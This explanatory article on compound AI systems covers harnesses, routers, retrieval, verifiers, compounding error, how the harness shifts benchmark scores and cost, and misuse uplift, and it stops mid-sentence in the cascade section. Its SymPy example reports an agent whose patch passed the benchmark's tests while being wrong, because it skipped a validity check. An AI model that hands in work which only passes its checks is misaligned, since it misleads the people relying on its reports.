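# Compound AI systems: how chaining models and tools creates competitive advantage and changes misuse risk

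## What a compound AI system is and how its parts work together

A compound AI system handles a task with several interacting parts, at least one of which is an AI model. The other parts may include further model calls, a search index, ordinary software such as a calculator or a test suite, and the code that passes work between them. Examples include a chatbot that looks up a company's documents before it replies and a coding assistant that edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. A single call to a language model that takes in text and returns text is not a compound system.

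The term dates from February 2024, when Matei Zaharia and colleagues published *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab. They defined a compound AI system as one that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, which may include several calls to models, retrievers (components that fetch documents) or external tools. Later definitions mostly restate this one. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write a compound system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. They exclude a model that has only been trained further. A compound system can use copies of a single model. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) studies systems that give many such copies different prompts or tools and then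 combine their outputs.

Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons to build a compound AI system. First, for some tasks, engineering a system around a model improves quality faster than training the model further. Second, a system can retrieve current documents that were not in the model's training data. It can also limit retrieval to documents the user is allowed to see. Third, developers can filter or check a system's outputs, which gives them firmer control than training alone. Fourth, applications need different levels of quality and price, and a single model offers only one.

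*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim about training with the example of Llama 3.1, a model family from Meta. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised training time from 7.0 million to 30.84 million GPU hours and added 2.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This example somewhat overstates the case for systems, because strong models already scored near the top of MMLU and had little room to improve. The boundary between model and system has also moved since 2024. Guo and colleagues describe how developers now train models to do some of the planning, tool use and checking that surrounding software used to do.

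### One bug, from report to patch

A user reported that SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, crashed when asked for a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic evaluation was off. The error message read "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. The bug became one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can repair real bugs in public software.

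Suppose a developer gives that report to a coding system. The *base model* is the trained model without the software around it. On its own, the base model could suggest a repair from whatever it retained of SymPy's code in training, but it could not open the current files or run them.

The *harness* is the software that runs the model as an agent, providing its loop, tools, context, memory and stopping rule. Many papers call it a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records the confusion between the two words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the file permissions and network access, the name of the working folder and, last, the developer's request. The model replies with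 either a message to the user or a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command that prints the file where SymPy defines points. The harness executes the command for the model, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds, until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

Each round adds to the prompt, so a long job eventually reaches the model's context window, the most text it can take in and produce in one call. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In any system that summarises, this step can change the meaning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". Longer text also costs more, so operators often set a *token budget*,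 a limit on how much text a system may read and write on a task.

An operator with several models needs a *router*, a component that decides which model handles each request. It might have a cheap model read the bug report and a stronger one write the repair. A *cascade* tries the cheap model first and calls the more expensive one only if a check fails.

SymPy's source code is far too long to paste into a prompt, so the system also needs *retrieval*, a way to find the relevant part. In the standard form that Chen and colleagues describe, software cuts the documents into chunks beforehand and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another. It then turns the query into a vector, picks the k nearest chunks and adds them to the prompt. A coding agent can often use an ordinary keyword search through its shell instead. Even the basic retrieval pipeline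 in *Compass* (2026) has 480 possible configurations, given six candidate models to write the answer, five values of k, four models to re-rank the chunks and four settings for how many chunks to keep after re-ranking. Because the settings are of different kinds, builders cannot tune them with the gradient methods used to train a neural network.

Once the model has edited the code, a *verifier* checks the output before the system accepts it, usually by running tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a repair passes SWE-bench Verified only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones. The benchmark applies this rule once, to grade the finished repair. In daily use, the harness can run a project's tests while the model is still working and add any error text to the next prompt.

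A single agent can do all of this, but a *multi-agent system* divides the job among several model-driven agents that exchange messages or delegate work to one another. In Magentic-One, for example, an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. Each handoff can introduce an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed failures in Magentic-One and another system, CaptainAgent. In ten of the 59 failed CaptainAgent runs they examined, the manager passed its team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents worked on the wrong question.

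An agent called CodeStory submitted a patch for the SymPy bug, and the patch passed the benchmark's tests but was wrong. With evaluation off, a SymPy function treated every number as having an imaginary part, which caused a crash. SymPy's developers fixed this by testing explicitly whether the imaginary part was zero. CodeStory's patch instead skipped the test whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the crash but also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the mistake with a new test that tries to build such a point, a case the benchmark's tests had not covered.

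### The arithmetic of a chain

A repair takes many steps, and a simple formula shows why that matters. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states it together with its two assumptions: errors at different steps are independent, and the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, then

P(chain succeeds) = p^n

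Ten steps at 95% give 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per step, the chain falls below one half at 69 steps.

Now add a verifier that catches a share c of the failures and allows one retry. Assume that the retry succeeds as often as a first attempt and that the verifier never rejects good work. A step then succeeds either at once, or after a failure that the verifier caught:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × c × p

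If p is 95% and c is 50%, p′ is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 97.4%, and the ten-step chain's success rate rises to about 77%. Retries add little work because only 2.5% of steps are retried. Most of the extra work is running the checks.

| Each step succeeds 95% of the time | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| Check catches half the failures, one retry | 77% | 59% | 26% |
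| Check catches all failures, one retry | 98% | 95% | 88% |

The quality of the check matters more as the chain gets longer. A model working without checks would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million per step to have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a task of that length, a puzzle of moving disks, by dividing the work into very small steps and catching errors at each step. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew. Few real jobs, and certainly not bug fixes, can be divided into such uniform pieces.

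### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The most doubtful assumption is that failures are independent. Suppose instead that every step fails on the same one request in twenty, because the model can't do that request at all. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time on average, but the whole chain now also succeeds 95% of the time, rather than 60%. Retrying doesn't help, because the second attempt fails too. Real systems lie somewhere between these two cases.

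Failures also cluster within a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If the retry in the example above succeeds 57.2% of the time instead of 95%, the ten-step chain succeeds about 70% of the time instead of 77%. The first failure may not have caused the later ones, since a hard task makes both more likely, but either way a retry helps less than the example assumed.

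Compounding error may not explain every disappointing agent. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability p^n. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of building a chatbot for static analysis, the examination of code without running it. A tool-using agent on the Qwen 72B model got 25.0% of tasks right, against 58.3% for another design on the same model, so adding parts can make a system worse. The agent averaged 4.8 steps, and the paper suggests compounding error as the cause, noting that at 90% per step, about 59% of runs would succeed. That is well above 25%, which compounding alone would produce only if each step succeeded about 75% of the time. *Less Is More* also records agents that called tools in exploratory loops without converging on an answer.

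Using a second model to check the first does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models in the vote probably explain part of that shortfall. Still, a verifier that resembles the model it checks is likely to miss that model's most common errors, so c may be much lower than the system's builder assumes.

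A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to c. If steps succeed 95% of the time, a verifier that approved everything would be right 95% of the time but catch no errors. As Wang, Wen and colleagues argue, the useful figure is how often the verifier accepts incorrect work.

Test suites do better than that hypothetical verifier but still miss some errors. Wang, Pradel and Liu rechecked patches from three tools that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed alongside the official fix. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. Their own generated tests showed that 29.6% behaved differently from the official fix. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so they inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11%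 of accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' success rates by 6.2 points according to their abstract and 6.4 according to their introduction. The 11% estimate, unlike the 7.8% figure, depends on a small sample.

An error that gets past a check can affect every later step. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response fully removed the error. Humans have not yet checked the annotations. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often systems recover from errors.

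### Performance gain, durable advantage and misuse uplift

Three claims about a compound system each need a different comparison: that it beats its base model, that its owner has a lead over competitors, and that it is dangerous in the wrong hands. People often treat a strong system as proof of all three.

*Performance gain* compares the system with its own base model on the same tasks. In the worked example it is 17 percentage points, from 60% to 77%. The gain is harder to isolate in real systems because, as Anthropic points out, testing an agent tests the harness and model together. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes a related problem, in which developers see a benchmark score move by a few points and don't know why. A fair comparison holds the model fixed and also reports the token budget, since a system that reads and writes twenty times as much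 text may score higher because of that extra text.

*Durable advantage* is a lead in quality, cost or customers that survives imitation and the release of better base models. The 17-point gain does not establish one, because a competitor who writes the same check gets the same gain. A new base model that succeeds at 97.4% of steps completes the chain 77% of the time without the check and about 87% with it. Better models can therefore shrink a harness's contribution without eliminating it, and the owner's lead depends on whether others can build the same harness. OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex harness, so any lead it has in coding agents cannot depend on keeping that code secret. Bolin also notes that users can point the harness at any model service with a compatible interface.

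*Misuse uplift* is the increase in a harmful actor's chance of success compared with the best alternative they already have. That alternative could be a search engine, a skilled accomplice, or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) inside a free harness, rather than the system's own base model. A large performance gain adds little uplift if the actor can get the same help elsewhere, but even a small gain can matter a great deal if it provides the one step the actor could not manage.

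When imitation makes a useful harness public, its owner loses the exclusive benefit, and everyone else, including harmful actors, gains the capability. The harness also becomes part of the baseline for later measurements, so the next commercial product may show almost no uplift over what is freely available, even though harmful actors can do more than they could a year earlier.

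## How much the harness adds when the model stays the same

Studies that test one model in several harnesses have found both small and large differences in scores. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in three harnesses on investment-banking work, and the average scores were within 0.3 points of one another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two harnesses whose scores on bug repair with OpenAI's o4-mini differed by nearly 48 points.

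Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which harnesses they chose. A model usually scores within a few points across popular harnesses that suit it, but a harness with the wrong tools or context handling can halve its score. Cost often varies far more than accuracy between harnesses.

### What the harness controls at each turn

On each turn, the harness chooses what text to send the model. Shorter text costs less, but the harness may cut something the model still needs. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a compression module added to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line. The test used ProgramBench, where an agent writes a program from scratch to match the behaviour of an existing one. Compression cut the text sent to Qwen3.7-Max by 54% and lowered its score by 4.9 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it cut the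 text by 77% and lowered the score by 3.9 points.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a cruder fault in a harness called Nanobot. In 38 of the 237 DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs they inspected, Nanobot replaced a tool's result with a notice about compaction before the model had seen it. On one repair task, the agent kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't write its first change until the 46th request.

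The harness also sets which tools the model can call. When Hu and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent four tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files, scores on ProgramBench rose by 4.6 points for the Qwen model and 3.5 for the DeepSeek model. A tool's name can matter too. Goose, an open-source harness, offers a shell and an image reader but no tool for reading text files. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen3.8-27B called unavailable tools in Goose 69 times, and 68 of those calls were to "read" or "read_file". It made no such calls in OpenCode, another open-source harness that has a read tool. Other models in Goose read the files through the shell.

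Removing tools can improve an agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues cite an account by the software company Vercel, which reported that the success rate of one of its agents rose from 80% to 100% after it cut the agent's tools from 15 to two.

Failed tool calls are common and often harmless. Yao and colleagues labelled errors in a sample of runs and found that the agent recovered from 89.8% of the tool errors. Of 1,400 runs that earned full marks, 403 contained an error of some kind. But recovering from a failed call doesn't guarantee that the agent resumes the task. On a certificate-recovery task, Qwen3.8-27B in Goose eventually read the right file and queried the database, but never wrote a plan and left six output files missing. In OpenCode, the same model had written the plan by its eighth request and went on to carry out the recovery.

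Last, the harness determines when a run ends. Most harnesses stop when the model signals that it has finished, which works badly with small models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the files the task required, and 85 of those ended with a normal exit.

Wang and Huang built their harness, Mingbird, around checks of the working folder that run before it accepts a claim that the job is done. The evidence for these checks is mixed. In an earlier paper, *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) switched off five of the six checks, and the score fell by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their later study, switching off all six changed the average by no more than 0.117 at any model size, and every confidence interval included zero. Removing a rule that blocks repeated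 calls had a much larger effect on the smallest model, lowering its score by 0.411. Mingbird had the highest average at every model size in its designers' own tests, but apparently not because of the folder checks.

The effects of individual harness parts don't simply add up. Hu and colleagues combined file tools, compression, a to-do list, sub-agents and optional instruction files into a harness called NanoHarness. It beat mini-SWE-agent by 7.4 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though compression and general-purpose sub-agents had each lowered scores when added alone. The text sent to the model grew by only 16% and 7%, so the extra text probably explains little of the gain.

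### The studies with large gaps

The widest differences that Zhang and colleagues cite come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that runs the same models in several harnesses. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 68% of bugs when run in SWE-agent, a harness designed for repairing code, but 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness. The same change of harness lowered GPT-5's score at medium effort from 46% to 12%.

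The gaps are smaller when both harnesses were designed for coding. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL.

Zhang and colleagues use cases like these to argue for the Binding Constraint Thesis, which holds that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often accounts for at least as much of the variation in scores as the model. They tested it with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or context compression. The improved harness added retries, better context selection and simpler tool descriptions. The full harness also checked each step and could return to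 an earlier state.

| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance averages 18.48 within rows, where only the harness changes, and 2.37 within columns, where only the model changes. The harness therefore produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

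That ratio depends heavily on the experiment's design. The experimenters chose three models because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard, then built three harnesses to be different. A wider range of models would have lowered the ratio. Hu and colleagues calculate that on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the best and worst harnesses for one model are 19.4 points apart, while Claude models in one harness span 22.8 points. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to comparable models and say that 7.8 is not a universal figure.

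The minimal harness may also be weaker than it needs to be. Hu and colleagues list Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at 64.9% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, well above the scores of all three newer models in the minimal column. The grid used a subset of tasks and stopped every run at 50 steps, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is some evidence that the harness is weak.

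Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking changes among nine possible comparisons. Three of the six depend on a half-point difference between two models, which is one successful run out of 200.

Outside coding, Starace's pre-registered study, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. According to Wang and Huang, changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. Whether a harness helped or hurt depended on the model. In one regression, where a positive coefficient means more correct answers, the third harness had a coefficient of 1.29 for the reference model but a net −0.84 for Anthropic's small Haiku model. The results also depend on which data the analysis includes. On the paper's "intersection slice", the third harness's advantage for the reference model was 0.08, indistinguishable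 from zero.

### The studies with small gaps

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, their pass rates were 48%, 50% and 50%, respectively. With MiniMax M2.5, they were 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest gap was 8 points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18. A separate count of failures in the paper shows up to two fewer solved tasks for each pairing of model and harness, which would make the largest gap 10 points. Either way, 50 tasks are too few to tell most of these harnesses apart.

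BankerToolBench gives firmer evidence that gaps between harnesses can be small. Its 100 tasks, such as building a valuation spreadsheet or a pitch deck, took human bankers an average of five hours each, and each task has a marking scheme that usually contains over 100 criteria. Lau and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in the same three harnesses, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. No harness was best for both models.

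*HarnessTax*, a UC Berkeley study by Pan, Yang and colleagues, covered more models. According to Tunguz's *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (2026), it tested 21 pairs of model and harness on 30 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. Of 42 comparisons between harnesses running the same model, one was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Chance alone would produce about two, and none survived correction for multiple comparisons. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who argues that good harnesses make good businesses, adds that the study could detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Its result is therefore compatible with every gap that Vats and Golev measured, and even with the gap between SEAL and Claude Code. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise reports that, on 100 tasks, a bare harness with a command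 line matched Claude Code and Codex in accuracy and beat them with some models.

### Poor matches between model and harness

Yao and colleagues have the best data for testing whether poor matches between model and harness explain the large gaps, because they ran ten models in the same seven harnesses. Their 274 general tasks involve files, records and software, and a program grades the finished work, giving partial credit. Harness choice changed the average score by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode, 34.3 in Nanobot and 25.9 in Goose.

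Goose and Nanobot had the lowest overall averages. The table shows the gap between the best and worst harness, calculated from Harness-Bench scores with and without those two.

| Model | Gap across all seven harnesses | Gap without Goose and Nanobot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.1 | 4.7 |
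| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39.2 | 6.8 |

This is a rough test, because removing low scorers after seeing the results will narrow almost any range. Still, Qwen's huge gap shrinks to an ordinary one, and half the models end up with gaps below 4 points. Some of the remaining gaps are probably noise, since Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, and even equally good harnesses would score differently by chance.

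Goose gave the best average of the seven harnesses for GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash, but it had trouble with Qwen, partly because Qwen kept trying to call a tool that Goose lacked. Other models worked around the missing tool.

Training can create or remove such a mismatch. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites Polar, a system that trains a model by reinforcement learning inside an existing harness. For one model, training added 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own harness, and 22.6 points in Codex. The gain was probably larger in Codex because the model had already learned to work in Qwen Code.

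If poor matches cause most of the damage, picking the best harness for each model should help little more than avoiding the bad ones. Yao and colleagues tried this by choosing a harness for each model on some tasks and testing the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed average scores by at most 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks fully completed by about 2.5 to 2.7 points.

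The harness generally affects how often a model completes every part of a task more than it affects the average score. GLM-5.3 averaged 68.6 in Codex and 70.3 in OpenCode, a difference few users would notice, but it completed every part of the task in 22.3% of runs in Codex and 35.8% in OpenCode. A user who has to find and finish the missing part of a report would care more about the completion rate.

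Poor matches between model and harness may not explain every gap. Kimi-K3's gap didn't shrink in the table, and on 26 tasks with images and other media it scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, although GLM-5.3-Flash scored 71.2 in Codex on the same tasks. Kimi-K3 and Codex may be another mismatch, but Yao and colleagues trace the causes closely for only some pairings.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, also shows a large gap between harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like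 figure because the Standard harness favours no provider. The higher score measures Astra together with OpenAI's context management, and the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, a system with general human-level intelligence. Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point difference does not reflect progress over time. Evidently, a competent, neutral harness can still lack features that a particular model uses very well.

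### Do better models need less help?

If the harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its contribution should shrink as models improve. Hu and colleagues tested this with ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, running each in both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode.

On issue repair, the gains did shrink for stronger Qwen models, with OpenCode's lead on SWE-bench Pro falling from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest. The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be good enough to use a complex harness before it can benefit from one. They also cite leaderboard results in which OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points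 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Open-ended work showed the opposite pattern. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the full set of 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 8.8 points higher in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7.3 points higher. On GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code repositories to carry out practical tasks, OpenCode likewise helped only models above a certain strength.

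In Starace's GAIA study, the most capable model gained the most from the harness at the harder level, as Wang and Huang report. Starace had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the harness. Yao and colleagues found evidence for that prediction in Harness-Bench, where models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. The rank correlation was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. Part of that correlation is automatic, because one disastrous harness both lowers a model's average and widens its spread.

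Some of the conflict could come from measuring gains in percentage points. Suppose a harness triples the odds of success on every task. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would rise to about 14%, one at 50% to 75%, and one at 90% to about 96%. The gain grows and then shrinks as the model improves, even though the effect on the odds stays the same. Wang and Huang ran into this problem with their small models. The advantage of their own harness appeared to rise, fall or peak in the middle depending on which harnesses and model sizes they included, and they concluded that they could not tell from their data which pattern was correct.

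This arithmetic doesn't explain the shrinking gains on issue repair. OpenHands multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 1.3 with Claude 4 Sonnet, so its effect fell even after allowing for the ceiling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 34%, was far from the ceiling. Hu and colleagues offer a better explanation. Unlike writing a program from scratch, issue repair follows a fairly fixed routine. Developers may have trained recent models on that routine, so the models would follow it without a harness.

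Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that improving the model cannot solve the problem. They compare the harness to the controller of a machine, because it determines what the model sees and how errors are fed back to it. A better model makes fewer errors, they say, but does not change how the system responds to them. They also point out that Anthropic has redesigned the parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing them.

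The claim about errors is too strong, because better models can do some of the recovery themselves. When Goose lacked a file-reading tool, some models recovered by using the shell, but Qwen3.8-27B often failed to, even though the harness was the same. Better models still can't see information that the harness has deleted, so that part of the argument holds.

These results suggest that the benefit of a given harness fades on familiar, routine tasks, but that it can still help the best models on new and harder ones. The evidence for the second claim is thinner, resting largely on two open-ended coding benchmarks, a GAIA result at one difficulty level, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

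### What the harness costs

Differences in token use are easier to establish, although the most striking figure is doubtful. Vats and Golev report that, with the Qwen model, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose's 28,000. They divide all tokens, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks solved. Their figure for Goose implies that it used about 13,500 tokens per attempted task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn. That is far too low for a harness that resends the conversation, instructions and tool descriptions to the model every turn.

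Goose's counter probably omitted most of that repeated text. Vats and Golev name differences in token accounting as one possible cause, but they consider the ratio sound because Goose reports a total. In Harness-Bench, by contrast, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, though Goose cost slightly more, at 28 cents against 24. The tasks and software versions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap between a ratio of 1.3 and one of 40.

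More plausible estimates of the cost difference between harnesses range from roughly nothing to a factor of five. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* found that Claude Code and Codex easily cost twice as much as basic harnesses. In the Berkeley study, according to Tunguz, the most expensive harness cost between 1.1 and 5.1 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.54 per solved task in Claude Code and $0.44 in Pi, a minimal harness. That pairing may be unusually wasteful because Sol is an OpenAI model and Claude Code is an Anthropic product.

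*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) traces the differences to three sources: the fixed text sent with every step, the amount of history the harness keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The fixed text is 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 100 steps, Claude Code would send about 1.6 million more tokens of fixed text than mini-SWE-agent. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. At the prices Yao and colleagues list for GPT-5.6 Sol, those extra tokens would cost about $6.30 at the full rate and 63 cents if the provider had stored them all.

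A light harness can still use more tokens than a heavier one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104. Because mini-SWE-agent's history grew with each step, it used the most tokens of the three harnesses. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cheapest and most expensive harnesses differed in cost by less than 10% on one set of tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the same set, the ratio was three to four.

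Higher spending often did not improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, but fully completed 24.8% of tasks, compared with 31.0% in OpenClaw. Nanobot made an average of 38 requests per task, and OpenClaw made 11. Longer runs can also fail to improve results. GPT-5.2 took about 30 minutes per banking task in OpenHands and 16 in OpenCode, which scored slightly higher.

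### Disclosing or locking the harness

Readers can't tell which harness was used when a score is reported with only the model's name. Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result include a "harness card" covering seven areas: the running environment and its limits, tools, context, scheduling and retries, logging, checks, and permissions. Readers could then see whether two published scores came from comparable systems.

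They accept two designs for comparing models. A *locked-harness* test runs every model in one specified harness. It is inexpensive to run and produces a clear ranking, but the ranking holds only for that harness and favors models that happen to suit it. A *factorial* test runs several models in several harnesses and reports how much of the variation in results comes from the model, the harness, and particular pairings of the two. The smallest version uses two models and two harnesses, and holds the tasks, environment and stopping rules constant.

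Both designs still need enough runs. The half-point reversals in Zhang and colleagues' own grid came from a factorial test with 100 tasks and two runs per combination. They acknowledge that disclosure has a gap as well, because a developer can try many harnesses, publish the best result and describe the winning harness honestly. To judge that result, a reader would also need to know how many harnesses the developer tried.

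Vats and Golev propose ranking pairs of model and harness instead of models alone, and reporting tokens and waiting time beside the pass rate. This suits a buyer, who will use and pay for the whole system. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model improves on the last one still needs a fixed harness. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra serve both purposes. The Standard score allows comparison between models, and the Provider Adapter score gives an idea of what Astra can do with better support. Scores with better support matter most in tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, because a badly matched harness would make a model look safer than it is.

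## Routing: choosing a model for each request or step

An operator with a fixed harness can still vary the model it calls, sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Prices differ enough to make this worth trying. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 leading models on ten datasets. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 65.6, and cost $416. Qwen3-235B averaged 55.1 and cost $22, but it beat GPT-5 on the three datasets covering software repair, short factual questions and instruction following. In hindsight, sending those three to Qwen and the rest to GPT-5 would have cut the GPT-5 bill by 26% and raised the average score by about one point.

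### The router's decision

For a request x, a router picks the model m with the highest value of

q(m, x) − λ × c(m, x)

Here q is the expected quality of the model's answer, c is its expected cost and λ is the weight the operator puts on cost. If q is the chance of a right answer and c is in cents, then 1/λ is the value, in cents, of one more right answer. Suppose a cheap model has an 80% chance of answering correctly for 1 cent, and an expensive one has a 90% chance for 10 cents. The expensive model adds 10 percentage points for 9 cents more, so it is the better choice only if a right answer is worth more than 90 cents.

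Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, trained a router for 11 models, most of them from 2023, with three different weights on cost. It scored 84.3% for $5.78 with no weight on cost, 79.4% for $1.41 with a moderate weight, and 74.3% for $0.83 with a heavy one. GPT-4, the best single model in the pool, scored 81.2% for $17.24. The models and prices are out of date, but operators still face the same kind of trade-off between score and cost.

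Routing can take into account response time as well as price. Li and colleagues found two models with nearly the same score and price on a test of tool use, but they estimate that one took 262 seconds to respond and the other took 32.

The hard part is estimating q before any model has answered. A simple router turns the request into a vector, as a retrieval system does. It then finds similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them. Avengers sorts past requests into 64 clusters and looks up which models did well in the cluster nearest to the new request. Other routers use a neural network trained to predict each model's success.

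A cascade decides whether to call a more expensive model after the cheap model has answered, so it can base the decision on that answer. In a pipeline with fixed steps, a developer can instead choose a model for each step when designing the system and use the same choices for every request. Cascades of language models go back to FrugalGPT (2023). RouteLLM (2024) trained a router on people's preferences between answers.

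### What a cascade saves and what it risks

Suppose a cheap call costs 1 cent and its answer passes the check on 70% of requests. The other 30% go on to a model that costs 10 cents. Every request pays for the cheap call, so the average cost is

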